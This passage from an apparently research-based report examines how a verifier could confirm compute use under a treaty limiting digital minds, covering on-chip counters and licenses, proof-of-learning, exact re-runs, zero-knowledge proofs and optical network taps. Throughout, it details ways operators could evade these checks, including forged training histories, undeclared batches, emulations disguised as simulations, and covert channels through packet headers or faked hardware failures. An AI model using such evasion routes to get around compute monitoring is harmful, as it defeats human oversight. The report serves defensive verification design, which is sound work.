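The blocks would take up very little space. Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if each block needed four times as many, the ten thousand blocks would use only 2% of the chip's transistors.

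Petrie's blocks limit a chip's work rather than log it, which may be closer to what a cap on digital minds needs. If the accelerator can do 2,400 units of work a day and has a declared job of 1,800, the verifier can license only 1,800 units, and the chip will stop before it can use the other 600 for a mind. An overstated job would still leave room for one. Because each block counts only the operations that pass through it, someone would also have to work out how those counts relate to the chip's total work. The proposal does not cover this, since Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop the use of stolen or smuggled chips in large numbers.

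### How a verifier knows that nothing is missing

Genuine certificates are little help if the operator can discard some of them. Baker and colleagues list several remedies, which a regime could combine.

The simplest record is a count that can only go up. The chip stores the number of certificates it has started or finished, perhaps by blowing a tiny fuse for each one, so that nobody can turn the number back. The verifier reads the count in a signed message containing a fresh nonce. If the count is 4,112 on January 1 and 4,530 on June 30, the operator must hand over 418 certificates. If it delivers 417, the verifier knows one is missing. Counting unfinished certificates matters for detecting digital minds, because a mind that started in February might still be running in July.

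A count of certificates misses work done while the chip runs other software. Baker and colleagues suggest a second counter that counts every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. They also suggest updating the firmware so that the owner can no longer turn secure boot off. Chip companies have tried this before, but their attempts had exploitable flaws.

Another approach keeps the chip's certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. When the chip starts up, the verifier sends it an encrypted password to store alongside them. If the chip can still return the password later, it has had power the whole time and should still have every certificate. This needs no permanent storage, but every crash or repair would leave a gap for the operator to explain, and a large site would have many such gaps.

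A third remedy is offline licensing, in which the chip runs at full speed only while it receives signed permission at regular intervals. To prevent missing certificates, the chip periodically sends its certificates out and restricts itself if no confirmation arrives in time, so an operator who throws certificates away loses the use of the chip. Ansari describes a RAND licensing scheme in which a GPU with an expired license falls to 1% of its normal performance. The permission can arrive over any channel, including a one-way link that lets data in but not out, so even a data center cut off from the internet could use offline licensing.

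With three-month licenses, an operator could run minds for almost three months before the chip slowed down. Daily licenses would shorten that period, but they would give the operator more work and make an interruption in the supply of licenses more dangerous. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the chip measures its license in clock cycles instead of calendar time, an operator can save up the allowance by leaving the chip idle.

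Licenses also let a rival government shut down another country's computers, which few governments would accept. Baker and colleagues propose a milder version, in which a small, known set of the prover's own chips grants the licenses and the verifier watches all communication with that set. The verifier would see every request but could not refuse any. This might be easier to negotiate for a treaty on digital minds, since the verifier mainly wants to know how much is running.

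Even if each monitored chip reports everything, the operator could connect it to chips that report nothing, or control it from a processor that sends unlogged instructions. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require its neighbors to present a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that they follow the same protocol. Alternatively, the controlling processor could list the identity of every chip in its cluster, which would reveal any addition or omission.

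Petrie and Aarne build a similar check into the encryption. Each guarantee processor gives its session key only to approved devices, so other chips cannot read the data they receive. The design could also require the processors to request approval from an outside body before forming a cluster, which would give that body a record of every cluster before it started work.

These neighbor checks work well against large training runs, which need many chips in constant contact. They can't detect a rogue chip that runs a mind by itself, because it has no neighboring chip to check it. To find that chip, the verifier needs an independent list of chips or a license that expires. Baker and colleagues also suggest recording the computing time that each certificate accounts for and comparing the total with the cluster's capacity.

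### Readiness and prototypes

In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought on-chip security was unlikely to become robust without a major effort, because the security features share a chip with hardware that companies design for speed. In April 2026, Ansari rated counters built into the chip, FlexHEG certificates and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades. That grade means a mechanism is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari gave the next grade up, "near-term", to licensing that builds on existing commercial attestation, as long as it doesn't have to resist a state.

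In 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported an effort to build a FlexHEG proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne referred to an existing prototype that used high-resolution measurements of power consumption. This prototype is far from a sealed device that reads every instruction. Its measurements could help to confirm a chip's own count of its operations, but two very different programs can draw similar amounts of power.

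Estimates of the work remaining on FlexHEG vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a team could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne propose a program costing $10–100 million, and their estimates for its main parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. They expect deployment within two to four years if the device is easy to combine with existing hardware, and later if it has to wait for the chip companies. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, less than half the low end of Petrie and Aarne's budget.

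### Crowds of agents and emulated brains

If all this worked, a verifier with complete logs from 10,000 chips for the six months to June 30 could learn a great deal about a large number of AI agents built on a language model. Certificates would identify the model. A detailed log would also record the dimensions of each block of numbers. On a server running a language model, one of these dimensions is normally the number of conversations being processed together, so the verifier could tell two hundred conversations from one, which is impossible with an attestation report.

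The count of operations is useful because it rises with both the number of copies of a mind and their speed, as Bostrom and Shulman think the amount of experience does. To get an upper limit on the population, a verifier could divide the operations recorded in the logs by the fewest that a mind could need. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it could run at most a hundred minds at normal speed if each needs at least 10¹³ operations a second, and at most one if each needs 10¹⁵. Nobody knows how many a mind needs, and more efficient software would lower the number for any particular kind of mind.

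An emulated brain would be harder to recognize. Petrie and Aarne note that an accelerator viewed in isolation may appear to do ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the larger job is. Shavit's snapshots would miss the emulation if the firmware copied only what it identified as neural network weights. A regime could have the chip copy all of its memory instead, but each copy would then contain a saved state of all or part of the brain, which the operator would have to keep for the inspectors even if the law being enforced banned creating such minds.

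The operator might also declare the emulation as a neuroscience simulation. All the certificates would then be present and accurate, but the verifier would still not know that a mind had been running.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that verifiers use improved software to reexamine old logs, so that an operator who fools today's checks still risks being caught later. This could help even more with digital minds, because researchers may one day agree on signs of a mind that nobody would recognize now. It would work only if the operator had kept the data behind the hashes, so the rules would have to specify how long operators must keep that data and who may open it.

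## Re-running or proving declared work

A hash in a chip's log commits the operator to certain data but does not show that the declared program produced that data. An operator could declare a training run, hash some plausible files and use the chips for something else. The most direct check is to re-run the declared program from a saved state and compare the results. Researchers first developed this method for neural network training and have since extended it to inference. An operator can also prove a result with a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the model secret.

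### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove ownership by documenting the work that went into it. A neural network usually starts with random weights. At each training step, the program measures the network's errors on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. The scheme turns a log of these steps into evidence:

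1. At every step, the prover logs which examples it used, a hash of them, and the settings, such as how far to adjust the weights.
2. Every *k* steps, the prover also saves a checkpoint of the weights.
3. When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it.
4. The verifier checks that the initial weights look random, or asks for an earlier proof if the prover started from an existing model.
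5. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and picks the largest moves, because forged histories tend to contain sudden jumps.
6. For each pick, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the *k* logged steps and measures the distance between its own result and the later checkpoint.
7. The verifier accepts the log if all these distances are below a threshold.

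The verifier can begin in the middle of a run because each step depends only on the current weights, the batch and the settings. Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, in a 78,000-step run. With a checkpoint every 12 steps, the prover would store 6,500 checkpoints. A verifier who checked one 12-step stretch from each of the run's 200 passes through the data would repeat 2,400 steps, or about 3% of the work. Less frequent checkpoints would save storage but make every check longer.

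### Numerical noise and the threshold

The scheme needs a threshold because two honest runs rarely give identical numbers. A computer rounds the result of nearly every calculation with fractions, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and sometimes which partial sum is ready first.

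These errors accumulate. When Jia and colleagues repeated ResNet-20's whole training run with the same initial weights and data, the final weights differed from the original ones by 97% of the distance between two independently trained networks. When they repeated one step at a time, the difference was only about 0.1% of that distance. PyTorch, a widely used program for training networks, has a deterministic mode that removes some of the randomness. This mode reduced the gap after a whole run to 58%, but it made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It is therefore better to check short stretches of training, with a tolerance larger than the noise but much smaller than the distance between unrelated networks.

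The check also accepts any false training history that stays within the tolerance. Other researchers soon published ways to pass it with less work than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that need even less computation and work across different settings of the scheme. All seven of the scheme's inventors worked on the paper.

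Fang and colleagues attribute the weakness to open problems in learning theory. Nobody has a precise model of how noise affects training, so nobody can choose the tolerance that best limits cheating. It is also unknown whether someone who already has the finished weights could construct a valid training history for them with less work than the training took. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version of the scheme is impossible until researchers understand deep learning better.

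A treaty verifier would need more than this. Jia and colleagues designed their scheme against a cheat who wants to use less computing than honest training takes. A state hiding a population of digital minds might be willing to use more, if it had enough spare computing to forge the proof.

### Tying a run to its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to meet that higher standard. In their proof-of-training-data, the prover hands over the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. It should be infeasible to find a different dataset that would also lead to the same final weights, even for a prover with a great deal of computing. To achieve this, Choi and colleagues take away the prover's freedom to choose the initial weights and the order of the data. Both come from a seed, a number that starts a random number generator:

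seed = hash(hash(*d*₁) joined to hash(*d*₂) joined to … joined to *r*)

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the training examples, and *r* is a short number that the prover can vary to run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character of one example completely changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the order of the data. The prover can no longer pick a convenient starting point. It also cannot craft an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that example.

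The verifier then tests whether the checkpoints fit the declared data. A network does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so Choi and colleagues measure how much better it predicts a given example than a set of examples held out of training. In an honest run, this advantage is greatest at the first checkpoint after the network saw the example and then fades. They found this pattern in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and in Pythia models with up to a billion, and it was clearer in larger models. Testing 1% of the data is enough to see it, which they estimate takes 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

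This test exposed invented checkpoints and histories spliced together from two different runs. It cannot expose data that the prover never declared, because the verifier has no examples to test. To catch such data, the verifier has to re-run the suspicious stretches of training, and this worked in the GPT-2 experiments. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches could still go undetected.

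They also exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, because the data do not exist when training begins. This is a serious gap for digital minds, which would probably keep learning from their own experience. A verifier could still re-run the logged steps of such a system, but the seed would no longer rule out a second training history.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme meant to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible, for a market where people earn money by training models for others. Provers must use assigned random seeds, and verifiers re-run randomly chosen stages, so provers cannot exploit a known selection rule. Provers also plant deliberate errors in some stages, and verifiers earn money for finding them, so verifiers who approve everything without checking forgo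 that reward.

In tests on two small image tasks, a verifier who re-ran 50 of 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) spent 6.1% of the training time. The design uses five verifiers for each task, which brings the total to about 30%. A single verifier would have a 99.5% chance of re-running at least one false epoch if a tenth of the epochs were false, and about a 40% chance if only 1% were. These odds are enough to deter a prover who cheats only to save on electricity. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that deterring a prover with an outside interest in the result may take stronger measures, and someone who wants to create a population of minds has such an interest.

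### Making runs repeat exactly

If two runs matched bit for bit, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero, and a cheater could no longer pass off a changed computation as noise. Researchers have made a lot of progress toward this since 2025, although exact matching often makes runs slower.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn, 2026) describes the most complete demonstration for training, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order on every chip, rounds at the same points, and computes each random number from a seed and a position. It treats extremely small numbers as zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so and the other chips have to match them. The training run used 48 H100s for about a month. An auditor can repeat any step of it on a single ordinary computer, which works through each GPU's share in turn, and compare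 the result with the published hash.

Donaghy and colleagues found that their software ran at about one-fifth the speed of optimized PyTorch on the same 48 GPUs. Hashing the model's state after every step slowed it by another 22%, though they expect to remove most of that delay. Making a run repeatable is easier on one kind of hardware. *DASH* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly do this as standard practice, even though it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Its improved scheduling makes the step that causes this slowdown up to 1.28 times as fast.

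Inference can be made repeatable with less overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a language model. The first version reduced throughput by 61.5%, and a later one by about 34%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from three generations of NVIDIA GPUs for a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. Another approach is to calculate only with whole numbers, because the order in which they are added doesn't change the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that this method gave the same results on two types of processor, and the same results on six machines as on one.

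Operators may not need special software to make inference reproducible. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran ordinary inference programs on NVIDIA GPUs and got identical results whenever the conditions were identical, except with a few models whose software lets parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. For the other models, a verifier can reproduce the numbers exactly if the operator records the chip model, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of conversations in each batch. The verifier does not need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models, and it matched every intermediate value in tests on a small language model. The result does not cover training, which uses more of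 the operations whose order varies.

Batch size is especially useful for counting minds because it affects the rounding. An operator who declares one conversation per batch but secretly processes eight will often produce slightly different numbers from the verifier's re-run. However, neighboring batch sizes sometimes give the same result, and batch size made no difference when a model was reading a text of more than about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Some newer software, such as that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, is designed to give the same result for every batch size. Cankaya suggests that a regime could require software without this feature to keep batch size detectable. Even then, an operator could run the extra conversations in a separate batch, leaving no trace in the declared one.

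### Conversations

Even when a language model's computation can't be repeated exactly, a verifier can still check its output closely. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software then uses random numbers to choose one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the token with the highest score. Numerical noise changed some of the choices.

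In one method, the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, and the verifier's copy of the model then picks the same token more than 98% of the time. When it does not, the verifier calculates how strongly its model preferred a different token and averages the result over many tokens. Three hundred tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version with its weights compressed to four bits each. Re-running also takes less compute than generating, because the verifier can feed in the finished text all at once, which often gives three to five times the throughput.

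Karvonen and colleagues point out a weakness in older methods that compare only the model's internal values. An operator could write any text, run the model over it and report genuine values, which would show that the model had processed the text but not that it had written it. Under rules about digital minds, an operator could use a forbidden model to write a conversation and report values from a small approved one. The shared seed removes most of the operator's freedom to choose the text.

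Re-running an AI agent's work requires longer records. An agent that reads web pages and runs programs receives new input throughout the day, and the verifier can repeat its work only if the operator has saved all of that input. The saved input may include customers' private data, so the re-run would have to take place in a secure facility.

### Brain emulations and other simulations

Jia and colleagues' argument about training also holds for any other program that advances step by step from one state to the next, such as a climate model or an emulated brain. The operator saves the state at intervals and sends the verifier a hash of each. It also logs the random seeds and all external inputs, which for an emulated brain would include the signals to its simulated senses. The verifier picks an interval, loads the state at its start, runs the program forward and compares the result with the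 next saved state.

Allowing a tolerance for numerical differences may work poorly for brain emulations. Training tends to absorb small errors, but in an emulation a rounding difference might determine whether a simulated neuron fires, and the effect could spread to other neurons. Two honest runs could then soon reach quite different states. The verifier would need to re-run very short intervals or rely on software that gives identical results on every run.

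If an operator declares one emulation and the re-runs match, the verifier has good evidence that the declared program went through the declared states. It can also count the steps between those states and calculate how much time passed for the emulated person, which it would need to know to enforce a cap on the amount of experience. But re-runs, like signed certificates, would not expose an emulation that the operator had declared as a neuroscience simulation.

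The method is also poor at counting identical copies. If two emulations start from the same state and receive the same inputs and seeds, they go through the same states, so a single set of records fits both. An operator could run ten copies and declare one, and no re-run could reveal the other nine. Software that repeats exactly makes this easier. On Bostrom and Shulman's tentative view, the ten copies would have ten times as much experience as one.

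Re-running an emulation also creates more of what the regime is meant to limit. If the verifier repeats 3,000 ten-second stretches, the emulated person relives 8 hours and 20 minutes, some of which might be bad. A regime that allows a limited number of emulations could count this time against the operator's allowance. Under a complete ban, inspectors who suspected that a program was an emulation would have to break the ban to check it. One-second stretches would reduce the total to 50 minutes but would require storing ten times as many saved states.

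### How many checks are enough

Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the verifier has to sample. The formula for the chance of hitting a false record also works in reverse. If the verifier checks *n* committed records at random and finds no fault, it can rule out any faulty share that would give so clean a result less than 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the faulty share is therefore at most

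1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The table applies this to a site where 10,000 GPUs work full time on declared jobs.

| Random checks, all clean | Largest faulty share | Work of this many GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If one mind needs one GPU, 3,000 clean checks would leave room for false records that conceal about ten minds running all the time.

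The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only half of them, the bound doubles, so 3,000 clean checks would limit the faulty share to 0.2%. If the operator can forge records that always stay within the tolerance, no number of checks will expose them, so exact repetition is worth a large loss of speed. The records must also represent equal amounts of computing. Otherwise the operator could put its false claims into a few enormous records that a random draw would probably miss. The verifier can correct for this by picking records with probability proportional to their size.

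The bound applies only to declared work. Even if every check passes, the verifier learns nothing about capacity that the declared jobs don't use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The verifier doesn't have to re-run anything if the operator can prove the result. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that the operator knows a set of weights matching a given commitment, and that the declared program, run with those weights on a given input, produces a given output. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights or the intermediate calculations, and the input can also stay secret.

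The prover translates the computation into a very large set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. It commits to the weights and the intermediate values, and the verifier tests the equations at random points. If any step were wrong, the test would almost certainly fail. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, calculate that their system has about 127 bits of security, which means a cheating prover would need on the order of 2¹²⁷ operations to succeed. Their verifier checks a proof in less than half a second.

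These systems cannot tolerate noise, so they need exact arithmetic. Liang and colleagues round the model's weights to whole numbers before generating a proof, and the proof applies to this rounded copy. If the operator served users with the original model, the proof would cover a slightly different computation from the one that ran.

The main obstacle is proving time. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds on a GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. They repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a new proof for every token, which is unnecessary if the verifier can feed in the finished text at once. *Sable* (2026) converts zkLLM's time to 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token, which implies that the 803 seconds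 already covered about 2,000 tokens.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight per token for a model with 32 billion weights, making it 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it uses a faster GPU. However, *Sable* does not yet keep the weights secret. FlashProve keeps them secret and needs 0.56 picoseconds for each weight that the model uses for a token. At that rate, a proof for 13 billion weights and 2,000 tokens would take about 15 seconds, compared with 803 for zkLLM.

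Proving every computation would still be impractical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that a proof takes roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as the computation itself, so an operator with 10,000 busy GPUs would need at least 100,000 more. But the sampling rule applies to proofs too. One GPU could produce 3,000 proofs in 28 days at 803 seconds each, or in about half a day at 15 seconds each.

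Two recent designs reduce the work further by proving only parts of a run. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover proves a sample of the model's layers, and the experiments range from GPT-2 to a single run of a model with 70 billion weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few that the verifier picks. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a model of 7 billion weights. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, and the prover has to show the verifier a small part of the model each time.

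Proving training takes far more computation than proving inference, because each training step involves a pass through the model, a second pass to calculate changes to its weights, and the changes themselves. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take half a year, even though the image network is less than a tenth of GPT-2's size.

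Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving something about the finished model. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses a test, so the trainer cannot prepare the model for it. The trainer then proves the model's score on the test. From measurements of the separate operations, they estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Such a proof does not show how the model was trained. But if experts ever agreed on a test for some sign of a mind, an inspector could use this method to apply it to a company's secret model without seeing the weights.

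An emulated brain would need its own proof system, since the existing ones for language models rely on shortcuts for the operations those models use. A proof might still require the emulated person to relive the sampled moments. The prover needs every intermediate value, so unless it saved them all during the original run, it would have to run those moments again.

A zero-knowledge proof of a computation does not show which chip performed it, when or where it took place, or how many times the operator ran it. An operator could run an approved model once on a rented GPU abroad, prove the result, and present it as a declared chip's work for the day, when that chip had been running a digital mind. To rule this out, the verifier would need separate evidence linking the computation to the chip, such as the chip's own signed log or a recording of the data that went in and out of it.

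## Recording traffic and testing memory from outside the chip

An accelerator receives programs and data and returns results over cables, so a device attached to the right cable can record this traffic even if every report from the chip is false. Cankaya's working draft, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, bases a complete verification system on this idea. The system is meant to work with existing AI hardware and use parts already on the market. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the monitored hardware cost.

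Cankaya argues that rival states should stop trying to build a complex chip that both can trust. Researchers have planted a backdoor in a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors during manufacture, which made it nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty would accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's system requires both sides to trust only optical parts that contain no logic.

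### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question, and a group of 256 GPUs computes the answer. The group can communicate with the outside world only over a monitored link. Guards control who enters the building, and sensors listen for radio or sound signals that could carry data around the link. The recording works like this:

1. The question arrives over the link, and the answer leaves one token at a time. Other users' conversations, file transfers and administrators' commands share the same fiber.
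2. A tap copies the traffic. In the simplest version, the tap is an optical splitter that diverts part of the light to a hashing device. This device has fixed circuits and cannot load new software. It hashes groups of network packets without knowing where one conversation ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes leave the building over a separate fiber. The operator and the verifier each note when a hash arrives. The device does not send timestamps, because someone could hide a message in their last digits.
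4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the device sent nothing else.
5. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which conversation or file.

The audit can happen months later, in a small sealed room inside the operator's own data center:

6. The verifier picks a random stretch of hashes and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.
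7. The operator supplies the stored traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation exactly, such as the batch size.
8. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, piece the conversation back together, run the declared model on the question and compare the answers.
9. The same computers check whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model is on the allowlist.
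10. If the computers agree with each other, a short result in an agreed format leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that they checked.

An operator who cannot produce data matching a hash has failed the audit. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the computers in the room disagree, no result leaves the room, and this also leads to an investigation. Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, since this is partly a political question.

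The sampling rule for re-runs applies here too, so a few thousand checks, whatever the volume of traffic, would probably catch an operator who regularly let a forbidden digital mind answer users in place of an approved model.

Encryption can prevent an audit of recorded traffic. Operators usually hold the keys to traffic inside their data centers and can hand them over once a session has ended. But Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes an exception for trusted execution environments that withhold their keys from the operator. The operator could store this traffic but could not decrypt it for an inspector. A verification regime might therefore have to restrict machines that use these environments, even though their attestation reports are useful.

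### How each side checks the other's devices

The verifier relies on the hashing device, so it will want to supply the device itself. The operator then has a rival's equipment reading its customers' data. The splitters in steps 2 and 3 make this tolerable. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibers so that light from one leaks into the other. An inspector can check the splitter under a microscope, or pull one out at random and take it to a laboratory. With a splitter on every link, each side can see what the other's devices send but cannot change it. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls this "watching the watchers".

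The verifier's device could still leak secrets through the exact timing or color of its light. The operator therefore passes the hashes through its own gateway, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at regular or random intervals. The verifier has no reason to trust that gateway, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent. On links that should carry data in only one direction, the sending end has no light detector and the receiving end has no laser.

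The operator can cheat too, by hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Every network packet has a header with fields that the sender can fill freely, such as port numbers and the starting number for counting data. Cankaya and colleagues design a gateway for the outside link that overwrites these fields. The new values must be random, because outsiders could use predictable ones to hijack connections. But if either side chose the random numbers, it could use them to send messages. So the operator and the verifier generate them together. Each side's device commits to a string of bits, both reveal their strings, and the gateway writes a 1 wherever the strings differ and a 0 elsewhere. If the operator's string is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's string. Both sides then check the gateway's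 output to confirm that it used the right numbers.

The auditing room needs stricter protection than the rest of the site because the verifier's computers inside it handle model weights and customer data in readable form, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. Cankaya's draft puts at least three small clusters in the room, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers so that they are unlikely to share a flaw. Every cluster receives the same inputs, and splitters let the parties compare all the outputs before anything leaves.

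Nobody has to trust the fast GPUs that do the re-runs, either. In each cluster, a small, simple computer gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the answer that the operator declared, so a compromised GPU cannot return the expected answer without doing the computation. The simple computer then compares the two answers. A dishonest device could still leak a single bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides have to agree in advance how many failures they will tolerate.

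Nuclear inspectors have used similar arrangements. A system called CIVET analyzes radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. CIVET runs one kind of analysis, whereas the auditing room would have to run large AI models and whatever screening software the parties agree on.

### Where the taps can go

The outside link is the easiest place for a tap because it carries little traffic. Cankaya estimates the output of a group of 32 servers with 256 GPUs, using speeds published by the AI company DeepSeek. The group generates about 385,000 tokens a second. A streaming service wraps each token in about 250 bytes of packaging, so the output comes to 96 megabytes (a little under one gigabit) a second, about a tenth of what a cheap network card could handle.

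The traffic between chips is thousands of times heavier. The eight H100s in a server can exchange several terabytes a second with each other, and each has a connection of around 100 gigabytes a second to the rest of the network. No tap could store all of that, and even a short delay would slow the chips down. Cankaya's estimates for each position are:

| Position of the tap | What it records | How much it can capture | Cost as a share of the data center |
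|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the outside world | Questions, answers, files, commands | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Models and data that the chips load, states that they save | Probably a hash of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of servers | Numbers that chips exchange while sharing a job | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | The same, for chips in one rack | Nothing without the manufacturer's help | No estimate |

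A splitter cannot divide an electrical signal. To tap copper, a device has to decode the signal and send it on, which adds about 60 nanoseconds of delay on current hardware. Alternatively, the maker of the network switch has to build the tap into its chip. Cankaya expects either method to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. The groups of chips that can communicate without their traffic reaching an optical tap are also getting larger. NVIDIA connects 72 GPUs with copper in one rack. Google's pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators, so a company could complete a frontier training run without any of its traffic crossing a tap placed between pods.

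Recording the traffic between chips is also easier than interpreting it. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to confirm from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared work. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that limits on how fast groups of chips can communicate avoid this problem, because they concern only the amount and rate of traffic.

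Most of the parts for an outside tap already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialized network devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, because financial regulators require a complete record. However, Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the complete gateway in software, at about 39 megabits a second, and a single data center link typically runs at 100,000. Other researchers have reprogrammed a network switch to scrub traffic at that higher speed, but both sides would have to trust the switch. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that a whole scheme, with special-purpose verification hardware and a data center that both sides have checked, could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

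### What stays invisible behind the tap

If the operator runs a hidden population of minds on some of the 256 GPUs, the minds can talk to each other, share a simulated world and copy themselves from chip to chip without sending anything through the outside link. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway does not directly prevent hidden work. It only makes the results hard to get out.

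For most rules on AI, this is nearly as good, because an operator who secretly trains a powerful model gains little if the model can never leave the building. But if a rule is meant to protect digital minds, running them may itself cause the harm. Someone could torment a digital mind for six months without needing any output.

Designers of these systems therefore try to limit how much unexplained information can leave. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system that tests how well an allowed computation predicts each token the operator sends out. Better predictions leave less room for a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that re-runs that tolerate some numerical noise leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to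 send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If re-runs match exactly, this channel nearly disappears. The operator could still signal by faking hardware failures in the middle of replies. At a normal rate of about 96 failures a day, with 13 bits in each, this would carry around 1,250 bits a day, or roughly 150 characters of text.

Signals could also bypass the link, for example by radio or along the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, at less than 1% of the cluster's cost. Cankaya's draft aims to keep such channels below some thousands of bits a second, because eliminating them is much harder. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. But that rate also carries 125 characters of text a second, enough for an operator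 to hold several written conversations with hidden minds at once, so a limit that prevents the theft of a model does very little to isolate a mind.

How easily the tap would reveal a hidden population of minds depends on their purpose. If the operator sold the minds' labor, their work would have to pass through the tap, and re-running the declared model would not reproduce it. A simulated society run out of curiosity would need only a command to start it and perhaps a yes-or-no answer at the end. Privately running a copy of one's own brain might need no more than that. The tap offers the least protection against such projects, which might also be small.

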